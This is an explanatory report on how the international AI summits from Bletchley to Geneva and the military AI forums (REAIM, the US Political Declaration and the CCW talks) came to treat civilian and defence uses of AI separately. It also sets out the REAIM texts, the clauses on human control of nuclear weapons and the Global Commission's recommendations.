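# AI Safety Summits and Military AI Forums: Membership, Scope and the Dispute over Defence

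## Two sets of meetings on AI and how they came to be separate

Most governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in one set of international meetings and its military uses in another. The general meetings are the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and are due to take place in Geneva in June 2027. Governments discuss military uses at a separate series of summits on military AI, under a US-led declaration, and in United Nations talks on arms.

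Civilian and military AI are harder to separate than the two sets of meetings. In September 2023 the AI in Weapon Systems Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, asked defence officials which of their targeting systems used AI. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, answered that most were still in research and development, but that during the recent evacuation of civilians from Sudan the military had worked with industry and used commercially available tools to find safe places and gatherings of civilians (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023, a transcript of oral evidence). Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister who sat on the committee, described the wider pattern in a debate the following April. He said that industry once looked to defence to fund research and hoped some of the results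 would pass into civilian use, but that private technology companies now spend so much that defence benefits from them (Hansard, 2024, the official record of Parliament).

### The forums in outline

The host of each AI summit chooses its theme and title. The UK called the first one the AI Safety Summit and devoted it to the most advanced AI models. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's science secretary, told Parliament a week later that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had signed the summit's declaration (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

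The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the second in Seoul in 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. They cover the full range of military uses of AI. At the Hague summit, the United States presented its Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a non-binding text that other states can endorse.

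The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, is much older than either. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led their talks on autonomous weapons. In New York, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. It approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. A year later it approved a broader one on military AI, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, that took up ideas from REAIM, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The military forums are REAIM, the Political Declaration, the CCW talks and the First Committee's work on military AI.

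### The basic terms

The Bletchley summit was about frontier AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that mainly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The threshold rises as models improve, so a frontier model from 2023 would not qualify now.

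Such models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military purposes. The term covers two different concerns. One is that a terrorist might use a civilian model to help make a biological weapon, which the UK put on the agenda at Bletchley. The dispute over the AI summits is about the other, that an army might buy the same model to plan its operations.

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces. Much of it, such as logistics, maintenance, personnel management, and search and rescue, has little to do with firing weapons. It also includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

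Even this definition is hard to apply to Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships. Sailors can operate it by hand or switch it to a mode in which it identifies incoming targets and fires by itself. That seems to fit the US definition, which James Cartlidge, then the UK's defence procurement minister, read out to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee and called helpful. Yet Cartlidge denied that Phalanx was *fully* autonomous, because a commander decides when to switch it on and people set its parameters in advance. In his view, the best regulation for such weapons already existed in international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight and whom and what they may attack. The UK has refused to adopt an official definition. The UK government's *Government Response to the Report* (2024), a formal reply to the Lords committee, explains that campaigners for a ban tend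 to treat any definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument.

The forums also differ in whether their agreements are legally binding. A treaty such as the CCW binds the states that ratify it, but a government can endorse the Bletchley Declaration, the REAIM texts or the Political Declaration and later ignore them without breaking any law.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, whereas the General Assembly can vote. Vincent Boulanin gives an example from May 2023 in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The chair of the GGE proposed a description of autonomous weapons close to the one above. China found it unclear and Russia thought the group had not discussed the matter enough, so the group did not adopt it.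 That autumn, Austria and other states brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly's First Committee. Russia voted against it and China abstained, but it passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

### How the split arose in 2023

For about ten years, diplomats discussing AI and international security talked almost exclusively about autonomous weapons, and they did so at the CCW. Boulanin describes 2023 as the year the convention lost this monopoly. Governments had come to see that AI could affect peace and security in many other ways, and within nine months they opened two new forums and brought the subject to the UN Security Council.

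REAIM came first, on 15 and 16 February. It originated in a 2021 decision by the Dutch Parliament that required the government to play a leading role in setting global norms for military AI. The organisers wanted to complement the expert talks in the CCW without repeating them, so they opened the discussion to everything the CCW left aside, from command and control to the protection of civilians. About 2,500 people came, from companies, universities and civil society as well as from 80 governments, whereas a GGE meeting usually draws around 200, mostly officials. The programme also included a wargame and product demonstrations.

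Meanwhile, civilian AI had become a political subject in its own right. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on "giant" AI experiments. The signatories included well-known AI researchers. Boulanin counts both events among the reasons AI reached the Security Council in July.

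The UK held the Council's presidency that month and made the AI meeting one of its signature events, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting on 18 July. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), UN secretary-general Guterres thanked the UK for convening the Council's first debate on AI. Boulanin reports that most of the discussion concerned chatbots and similar tools and their misuse for political ends. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned that because the technology is largely dual-use, people could also misuse it to develop weapons, including biological ones. Speakers also discussed how armed forces themselves might use AI, particularly the danger that AI in nuclear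 command and control could upset global stability.

So civilian and military AI were discussed together that summer, at the invitation of the government that was about to host the Bletchley summit. Russia, however, questioned whether the Council was the place to discuss the risks of AI and pointed to the CCW as the appropriate forum for discussing military uses.

By November the two subjects were being discussed separately again. On the first of the month, the First Committee in New York approved the resolution on autonomous weapons. The same day, at Bletchley Park, ministers and company executives opened a summit that, according to Boulanin, dealt only with civilian applications of frontier AI. He describes how states could use REAIM to discuss the risks of armed forces adopting AI irresponsibly, and the AI summits to discuss dangers that start with civilian AI, including its misuse for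 violence. This division looks sensible in hindsight, though it is much less clear that anyone planned it.

### Design or accident

There is good evidence that the government deliberately left defence out of the Bletchley summit. On 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit, Cartlidge told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the prime minister would hold an international meeting on AI safety and that it would not include defence. He repeated the point near the end of the session and gave no reason either time. In between, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked him whether the government would build on the Security Council debate and make autonomous weapons a significant strand of the summit. Cartlidge talked about the CCW, NATO and other partnerships but did not answer the question about the summit.

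The summit's narrow focus most likely came from a wish to avoid duplication, though the evidence for this is thin. Boulanin writes that the focus "was interpreted as" an effort not to repeat or compete with existing processes, including the military debates in the CCW and the Security Council, but he does not say who interpreted it that way. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an official introduction to the event, UK government officials wrote that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative", but they were referring to work on misinformation, bias and mass automation. The bodies they named as already at work were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, none of which is a military forum. The officials may well have reasoned the same way about the CCW and REAIM, but they did not write this in the introduction.

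Security was also on the summit's agenda. The UK government chose misuse as one of two risks to focus on, gave biological and cyber attacks as examples, and said it aimed to combat misuse by non-state actors. On the second day, according to a UK government statement (2023), government leaders and companies recognised the importance of testing new models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". The organisers therefore included attacks by terrorists or criminals using a civilian model, but excluded a state's own use of AI in its armed forces. Donelan kept to this distinction when she reported to Parliament. Stephen Doughty, an opposition MP, asked whether the government was assessing how hostile states were already turning AI into a weapon. According to Hansard, she answered that the summit had discussed misuse and that AI could amplify existing risks in biochemical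 warfare.

The meetings may be separate partly because different ministries started them. Donelan's science department leads on AI across the UK government, and she launched the formal preparations for Bletchley. Hall and Ray (2023) report in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that the United States sent its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. The Dutch foreign ministry started REAIM. In its February 2024 response, the UK government described a similar arrangement at home, with the defence ministry working on military AI through the GGE and REAIM, and on threats from frontier AI with the science department and the new AI Safety Institute.

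This cannot fully explain the separation, at least in Britain's case. British officials had played what their government called a prominent role at The Hague in February, and the foreign secretary had chaired a debate on both AI safety and military AI in July. A defence minister announced two months before the Bletchley summit that it would not cover defence. The British government knew both sets of meetings well enough to have combined them if it had wanted to.

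The separation looks mostly like an accident of timing. When the UK announced its AI summit, the CCW talks were a decade old and the Dutch Parliament had acted two years earlier. But the UK deliberately left defence out of that summit, which was the first in the series.

Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, told the House in April 2024 that the Bletchley summit had been welcome "but it did not cover defence", according to Hansard. His committee had already urged ministers to apply the principles of the Bletchley Declaration to defence. The UK government had replied that those principles were well aligned with its own for military AI, and that it would look at ways to apply them more explicitly. Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, another committee member, hoped that weapon systems would be "part of the conversation at future summits", according to Hansard's *Artificial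 Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who closed the debate, maintained that the GGE was the most appropriate forum for international cooperation on autonomous weapons.

Neither of them persuaded the other that afternoon, and it is still unsettled whether the AI summits should take up defence or leave it to the military forums.

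## What the general AI summits cover and how they have treated defence

The hosts of the AI summits have kept defence off the main agenda in different ways. The UK chose a narrow subject for its summit in November 2023. France chose a much broader one for February 2025, and a footnote restricts that summit's main statement to civilian AI. But during the summit, the French defence ministry held an afternoon of talks on military AI elsewhere in Paris, and France gathered support for a separate declaration on AI in weapons.

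### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's introduction to the summit first described AI safety broadly, as preventing or reducing deliberate or accidental harm from AI to anyone from a single person to a whole nation. That would cover a targeting system that mistook a bus for a troop carrier. The government then limited the summit to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, and concentrated on misuse and loss of control. It also wanted to keep the meeting to around 100 people so that the discussion would stay focused. The introduction did not mention armed forces.

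The limit to frontier AI excluded most but not quite all of the military AI of the time, since a senior officer already saw a use for general-purpose models in finding targets. The British systems in development in 2023 were mainly for recognition tasks, such as finding a tank in an image. Eight weeks before the summit, Lieutenant General Copinger-Symes told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that generative AI could help to train them. If most of the available photographs showed enemy tanks against dark-green European backgrounds, a system might miss the same tank in a desert. The military could give a generative model a picture of the tank and ask for versions with other landscapes and camouflage. He was "pretty confident" that this would work, though he had not tried it himself.

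On the first day at Bletchley, the governments agreed a short joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying disinformation. They listed areas of daily life where people already used AI, from housing to justice, and called for appropriate human oversight. They did not mention armed forces, weapons or national security. The closest reference was in the opening sentence, which said AI could enhance "human wellbeing, peace and prosperity".

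Although UK officials had stressed misuse by non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, the declaration refers only to "intentional misuse" and to catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", without specifying who might cause it. Read literally, this wording would cover a government that used a frontier model to attack another country's power grid. This may be why the Lords committee thought ministers could apply the declaration's principles to defence without rewriting them.

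Participants spent much of the first day in eight roundtables, and the chairs' notes are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In the discussion of misuse, participants concluded that the latest models made it slightly easier for unsophisticated "bad actors" to design biological or chemical weapons. The discussion of loss of control came closer to the military forums' concerns. Participants agreed that some decisions "should not be handed to an AI system", but the notes contain no examples. For diplomats who work on autonomous weapons, the obvious example is the decision to kill someone. Participants in the same roundtable were willing to consider pausing some frontier AI development, so they were not avoiding controversial subjects in general.

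The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that military AI "was not the main subject of discussion on either day" but that participants noted it as a further risk. It does not record who raised the subject or what anyone said about it. The remark appears in a passage on present-day harms, next to disinformation and election integrity, rather than among the dangers of frontier AI. In the next sentence, the UK and other countries welcomed the REAIM summit held in The Hague that February.

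That passage gives some support to the idea that the UK wanted to avoid duplicating other forums. The introduction to the summit had named only civilian bodies as already at work, but when military AI came up afterwards, officials could point to REAIM. This evidence is weaker than it might seem, because they wrote the summary after the summit, and citing REAIM was an easy way to deal with a subject they had not planned to discuss.

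China's possible attendance may have been another reason for excluding defence. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, predicted in August 2023 that if China came to the summit, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". Writing in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), he said that China should attend and that he saw little hope of global agreement on military AI in any case. He cited the stalled UN talks on autonomous weapons, which he said the UK itself had blocked at stages. In September, Cartlidge assured the Lords committee that the government understood public anxiety about AI and was holding the summit for that reason, then added the caveat that the summit would not cover defence.

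CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary published after the summit, extends this explanation to subjects outside defence. In it, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that even the discussion of cyber attacks seemed to concern only non-state actors. People working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried a great deal about China, including industrial espionage and the theft of AI companies' intellectual property. Frank thought an argument between rivals would have been incongruous after such an effort to bring China in. He argued that biological weapons were easier to discuss because every country present had joined the treaty that bans them. Nearly all had, but Israel, which attended, had not.

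The documents from the two days fit this explanation. China supported the declaration, which does not mention national security. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed with leading AI companies on a plan for testing new models. Their statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), mentions "national security" four times, calls it a critical domain for tests and sets out plans to work with other governments that had "aligned interests". Two texts are limited evidence, and a plan for testing models has more reason to mention national security than a general declaration does. No British official gave China as the reason for leaving out defence, but Jones made his prediction in advance and it came true.

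Even the smaller group was thinking about what a model might let an attacker do. The participants did not discuss in their statement what their own armed forces should or should not do with models that had passed the tests.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted both the next AI summit, in May 2024, and that year's REAIM summit. It had as good an opportunity as any government to bring the two subjects together, but it held the summits as separate events.

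The Seoul summit in May drew a similar range of countries to Bletchley, though most sent ministers instead of leaders. Its main texts were the Seoul Declaration and a ministerial statement. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institution, describes a commitment to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and a list of principles that includes "meaningful human oversight". Diplomats use very similar language about human control of autonomous weapons, but the summit's signatories were setting out principles for AI safety in general.

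More concretely, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to build an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had each set up an institute by the time the Brookings commentary came out. None of the institutes was a regulator, and they still had to agree on risk thresholds and how to test for risk.

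Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring its models' risks, to define a level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to deploy a model that exceeded that level. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. As Brookings describes these promises, a company could keep them all and still sell a model to an army, provided the model stayed below the company's own threshold.

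The summits also began to widen in scope at Seoul. The governments adopted innovation and inclusivity as aims alongside safety, but said little about what anyone should do next on the two new aims. Brookings saw a risk in this, arguing that the process would succeed only if governments could keep it focused on safety.

### Paris, February 2025

France moved away from that focus. It called its event the AI Action Summit and promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The organisers wanted to demystify AI and planned a week of demonstrations of its uses, with an emphasis on the arts and young people. More than 700 people and organisations took part in five working groups beforehand. techUK, a British trade association, lists the summit's five tracks as jobs, trustworthy AI, uses of AI in the public interest, culture and innovation,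 and global governance. None of these was about defence, although the organisers could have included it under global governance or trustworthy AI.

The main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. A draft dated 30 January leaked before the summit, and Transformer's *Leaked* reported that the draft "barely mentions AI risks" and did not follow up on countries' promises at Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text, the governments wrote that they had discussed AI and energy at a summit for the first time, although Brookings had listed energy consumption among the needs that the Seoul summit touched on. They also backed a public interest AI initiative to support shared digital resources and help countries build their own capacity.

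A footnote in the copy of the statement circulated by the Council of the EU (2025) limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". The drafters presented this as the approach of the previous summits. That fairly describes how the UK had planned the Bletchley summit, but the Bletchley Declaration itself has no such restriction. The footnote turned what had been each host's choice into something closer to a rule, with the earlier summits as precedent.

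France probably needed the footnote because its statement was so broad. At Bletchley, officials could leave out defence by talking about frontier models and terrorists. A statement about AI for all people and the whole planet, covering work, energy and public services, would seem to include armies unless it explicitly excluded them. This is an inference, since the footnote cites only precedent.

UN Secretary-General Guterres also kept to civilian subjects in *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*. He warned that a few countries and companies held most of the power over AI and that this could deepen geopolitical divisions. He called for "global guardrails" and for a world without AI "haves" and "have-nots". He did not mention weapons or armed forces, though he had taken part in the Security Council's debate on AI and international security eighteen months earlier.

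#### The Military Talks

On the afternoon of 10 February, the first day of the summit, the French defence ministry held its own event at the École Militaire, a complex of military colleges in Paris. The programme in the ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes Military Talks "alongside" the summit for what it called the defence AI community, meaning military delegations and manufacturers, together with diplomats and researchers. The ministry wanted armed forces to exploit AI's full potential and to develop and use it responsibly.

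After an opening speech, Shashank Joshi, a journalist at *The Economist*, spoke about AI on the battlefield. Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of NATO's two supreme commanders, then discussed its future military uses with Bertrand Rondepierre, the head of France's defence AI agency. Speakers from the arms company Thales and the drone maker Parrot joined round tables on evaluating models and running them with little computing power. An industrial exhibition ran during the breaks.

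Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI moderated one of the last sessions, "Frontier AI in Defence: Opportunities and Risks". Frontier AI had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, while in Paris its military uses were covered in a fifty-minute session at a side event, held at the same time as a round table on energy-efficient AI.

#### The declaration on weapons

France also used the occasion to promote a declaration on AI in weapons. Its English title is the "Paris Declaration on maintaining human control in AI enabled weapon systems", according to the *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025), which the EU delivered later that month at a security forum in Vienna.

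France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, describes the central commitment as an undertaking not to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating totally outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The signatories also committed to keeping humans responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI in the military domain.

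The scope of the Paris declaration depends on the word "totally". Cartlidge had argued that the Phalanx gun was not fully autonomous, because a commander decides when to switch it on. By that reasoning, a state could sign the declaration and keep its Phalanx guns, and probably buy far more capable weapons, as long as somebody in the chain of command had activated them. The declaration rules out only machines that no commander controls at all, which few armies would want.

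French politicians have sometimes read more into the declaration. In July 2026, members of the National Assembly amended a draft resolution on autonomous weapons to add a reference to it. Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) wrote in the amendment, *Amendement N° AE2*, that France and some thirty other countries had promised never to use lethal autonomous weapons. The passage they quoted does not amount to such a promise, because it has the same qualification about weapons "completely" outside human control. They added that the commitment needed to be more precise and that governments needed to act on it.

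Sources differ on how many countries signed the weapons declaration. Sofia Romansky, an analyst who spoke at the Military Talks, counted 26 co-signatories, mainly European, in *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, an article from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The European Union put the number at 27 two weeks after the summit, and France later put it at 28. These figures may be compatible if Romansky left out France and another country signed later. By any of these counts, the declaration had fewer than half as many signatories as the main statement, which had 60 according to Romansky.

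Romansky thought that the summit "broke status quo" by addressing military AI directly. She was right that no earlier AI summit had come with a military event and a declaration on weapons. But she also noted that the summit itself was mainly about civilian AI and that neither of its two texts created concrete measures. A government could endorse the main statement, ignore the weapons declaration and skip the event at the École Militaire. France had added defence alongside the summit but kept civilian and military AI separate within it, and had put that separation in writing.

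French officials kept the subjects apart even though they saw them as related. In the same submission to the UN, France argued that the dual-use nature of AI would intensify an arms race, and that armed groups might use off-the-shelf civilian technology to surprise their enemies.

### New Delhi, 2026

India called its event the AI Impact Summit. French president Emmanuel Macron, who had hosted the previous summit, gave a keynote. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, he wanted AI to be accessible to all populations, environmentally sustainable and useful to developing regions, particularly Africa. He worried about the concentration of power in large technology companies. He also asked India to join a coalition of countries that would ban social networks for children under 15.

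An Indian general also gave a keynote, on military decisions. This made the subject part of the summit itself, which France had not done with its Military Talks. The speech did not commit India or any other government to anything.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), a civilian agency, announced the plans in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two priorities are using AI to drive prosperity and progress for everyone, and ensuring that people use it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit and bring in important participants.

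As of August 2026, the announced programme did not include defence. The second priority could include it, since responsible use is also REAIM's declared aim. The organisers have also said they want the framework to stay open to new developments. In the months before the summit, they will hold preparatory events and consultations, called Road to Geneva, for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. A government that wants to discuss military AI in June would do best to raise it there.

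Geneva is also where the parties to the CCW meet to discuss autonomous weapons. The same diplomats can more easily attend both the summit and the CCW meetings, but the Swiss organisers can respond to calls to put weapons on the summit agenda by pointing to the CCW. The United Arab Emirates is to host the following summit, in 2028.

### From catastrophic risk to economic benefit

The pressure to move away from catastrophic risk began at Bletchley. On the first day of the summit Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked in a speech at the American embassy in London whether a faulty algorithm that cost an elderly man his healthcare plan was not "existential for him". Many civil society organisations that had not been invited to Bletchley Park met at the British Library. According to CSIS, critics from civil rights groups and trade unions feared that powerful companies had taken over the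 idea of AI safety and that policymakers were neglecting bias, discrimination and jobs. The UK government's summary acknowledges some of these concerns and records a call to tackle current harms with the same energy as future ones.

Later hosts widened the agenda in the direction these critics wanted, adding work, culture, energy and access for poorer countries. Military AI is also a present-day harm, and British officials had listed it as one, but it was not central to the criticism CSIS describes. The hosts could therefore answer most of the summits' critics without discussing defence.

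The change of emphasis made it harder to bring military AI into the main texts. At a meeting about catastrophic harm, a participant can ask why the agenda covers the danger from a terrorist's use of a model but not the danger from an army's. Participants have no equally obvious way to raise the subject in a discussion of jobs or public services.

A government could in principle present military AI as a benefit. In its UN submission, France described drones that carry cameras, infrared sensors and ground-penetrating radar, with AI that estimates how likely a patch of ground is to contain mines. It also described robots that look for survivors in dangerous terrain and satellite images that help relief workers assess damage. These uses would fit into a summit on the social benefits of AI, but a host who invited armed forces to talk about clearing mines would find it hard to stop other delegations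 from asking about targeting.

The broader summits made more room for military AI, and discussion of it has grown since 2023, mostly at side events and in speeches that the governments endorsing a summit's main statement do not have to answer. Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting with a fixed agenda, and it produced one sentence acknowledging the risk of military AI and another pointing to REAIM. Paris was a week of events, so the French defence ministry could hold its own event without asking other governments to change theirs.

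## The REAIM summits and the US declaration on military AI

States have agreed on three texts at the REAIM summits, and on most subjects each text is more specific than the one before. But support from the major powers has declined. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text, and the United States has stopped work on its own Political Declaration.

### How REAIM works

REAIM has no permanent organisation and depends on a government offering to host each summit. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the first with South Korea as co-host, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, with Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom joining as co-hosts. The third was due in the second half of 2025, but Spain held it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

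Much of the preparation happens at regional consultations. In the first half of 2024, governments held workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online event for Europe and North America. RSIS thought these meetings mattered most because they gave smaller and poorer countries a chance to work out their positions on military AI. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands led another round before the 2026 summit, with France and Kenya among their partners. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has advised successive hosts. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) covers the later round and includes region-by-region results from a tabletop exercise on how armed forces should buy AI and check that it works.

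The summits are partly diplomatic conferences and partly trade fairs. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023), the summit in The Hague drew participants from 100 countries and offered about 35 breakout sessions, 20 demonstrations of AI and a student hub. In A Coruña, the second day included a speech by the Spanish foreign minister, a panel on how companies should behave and an exhibition of AI in use. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program REAIM 2026* (2026) set aside half an hour after lunch for the final statement. The topics ranged from AI-enabled weapons and cyber operations to personnel management and bomb disposal.

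Each summit has produced a non-binding document that states can endorse at the summit or later. The Hague document invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. The Seoul document invited states to join, and welcomed companies, universities and other organisations that wished to "support and associate with" it.

### The three texts

The main provisions on five subjects were as follows.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
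|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI | Responsibility can never pass to machines | States and individuals answer for actions and omissions |
| Testing | Adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | Further discussion of testing protocols | Test systems for defined uses and include testing in procurement |
| Training | Users should understand a system's limits and possible biases | Users should be able to understand and trace outputs; further discussion of training | Structured training before operational use, including for people in the chain of command |
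| Chain of command | No provision | No provision | Clear chains of command, so that individuals are responsible |
| Legal review | No provision | Develop effective review procedures | Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |

REAIM's Call to Action (2023) consists largely of points the endorsers recognise, acknowledge or stress. Only two of its 25 points are invitations specifically to states, one to build up knowledge of military AI and the other to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles.

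The endorsers recognised that an army that is slow to adopt AI may find itself at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it without enough research and testing may cause harm by accident. They did not suggest how much testing would be enough. They also wanted human oversight that took account of people's limited time and capacities. This is difficult because armies often hand a task to a machine when people are too slow to do it.

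In REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), states were firmer about responsibility and more specific about the risks. They called for particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, systems that support decisions in combat, and cyber, electronic and information operations. They also agreed that people should keep appropriate "judgement and control over the use of force". However, they committed only to further discussions about developing measures for testing and training. RSIS criticised the lack of guidance on implementation and argued that the Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it.

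Legal review shows why resources matter. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many of the Blueprint's endorsers therefore already had a duty to carry out the reviews it encouraged. RSIS points out that only a few countries have the capacity to conduct these reviews, and that the protocol does not define how to conduct them. AI makes them harder because it is not a countable object like a missile. An army could use the same model to summarise maintenance reports one month and rank targets the next, and its lawyers would have to decide whether the second use made it a new weapon.

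REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) is much closer to a set of instructions. It recommends that states keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and consider using digital forensics and post-operation reviews to establish who was responsible. It suggests that each government appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent". It also recommends that decision-support AI systems leave room for human judgement, and lists training and fatigue among the factors that affect how much human involvement is appropriate.

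Under the testing provision in Pathways, an army should link each system to the uses for which the army has tested and validated it. If engineers had tested the British tank-recognition systems described earlier only on tanks in dark-green European landscapes, the army would have to test them again before relying on them in a desert.

All of these recommendations are voluntary. Pathways addresses them to "all stakeholders, as applicable", and several apply only where appropriate or where consistent with national security. A government could endorse Pathways and decide that very little of it was applicable. Even so, an opposition politician or a military lawyer could use the text to ask whether the defence ministry had carried out a legal review or trained the operators. The 2023 text provides much less basis for such questions.

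### Human control over nuclear weapons

The promise to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons did not follow this pattern, appearing in 2024 but not in 2023 or 2026.

The Call contains nothing specific to nuclear weapons. Its closest passage is a general commitment to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". In Seoul, states added that it was "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They said this was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The French news agency AFP led its report on the summit, *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), with this clause.

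The clause covers more than the order to launch. "Informing" a decision would naturally include analysing the radar and satellite data that show whether missiles are on their way. A government that left this analysis entirely to AI would break the commitment even if its president personally gave the order. Two months after the Seoul summit, the leaders of the United States and China agreed on the narrower point that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that they signed no formal agreement.

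The 2026 text, Pathways, does not contain the word "nuclear". It keeps a general principle that AI systems for decision support "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and it suggests that states consider crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of escalation. Pathways is described in its own text as building on the Call and the Blueprint, so a state that endorsed the Blueprint has not withdrawn any commitment. But a state that endorsed only Pathways has made no specific promise about nuclear weapons.

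Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026) calls this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains well why these states would avoid a treaty, but it explains less well why a non-binding sentence was lost, because the United States had endorsed the Blueprint with that sentence in it and the United Kingdom had co-hosted the summit. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed, are also listed as endorsers of the 2026 text in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

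### The Global Commission's report

When Pathways was drafted, the Global Commission on REAIM had already made a stronger proposal on nuclear weapons. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at the 2023 summit, and the commission published its final report five months before the summit in A Coruña. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The 17 other commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Boulanin was one of its expert advisers, and Sofia Romansky, who had spoken at France's Military Talks, coordinated the drafting of the report.

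The central idea in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) is that engineers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development instead of checking for it at the end. The commissioners made five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law, in enough detail to identify which uses are unlawful.
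2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, supported by training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue on military AI among states, industry and civil society. A yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point, and the dialogue could later find a home in the UN or an existing secretariat.
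5. Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build up their own.

The nuclear recommendation has a stronger legal form than the Blueprint but is narrower, because it covers only the decision to authorise use. The commissioners said governments could pursue the commitment through an international agreement or through national policy declarations, which are easier to make but would not normally bind a later government.

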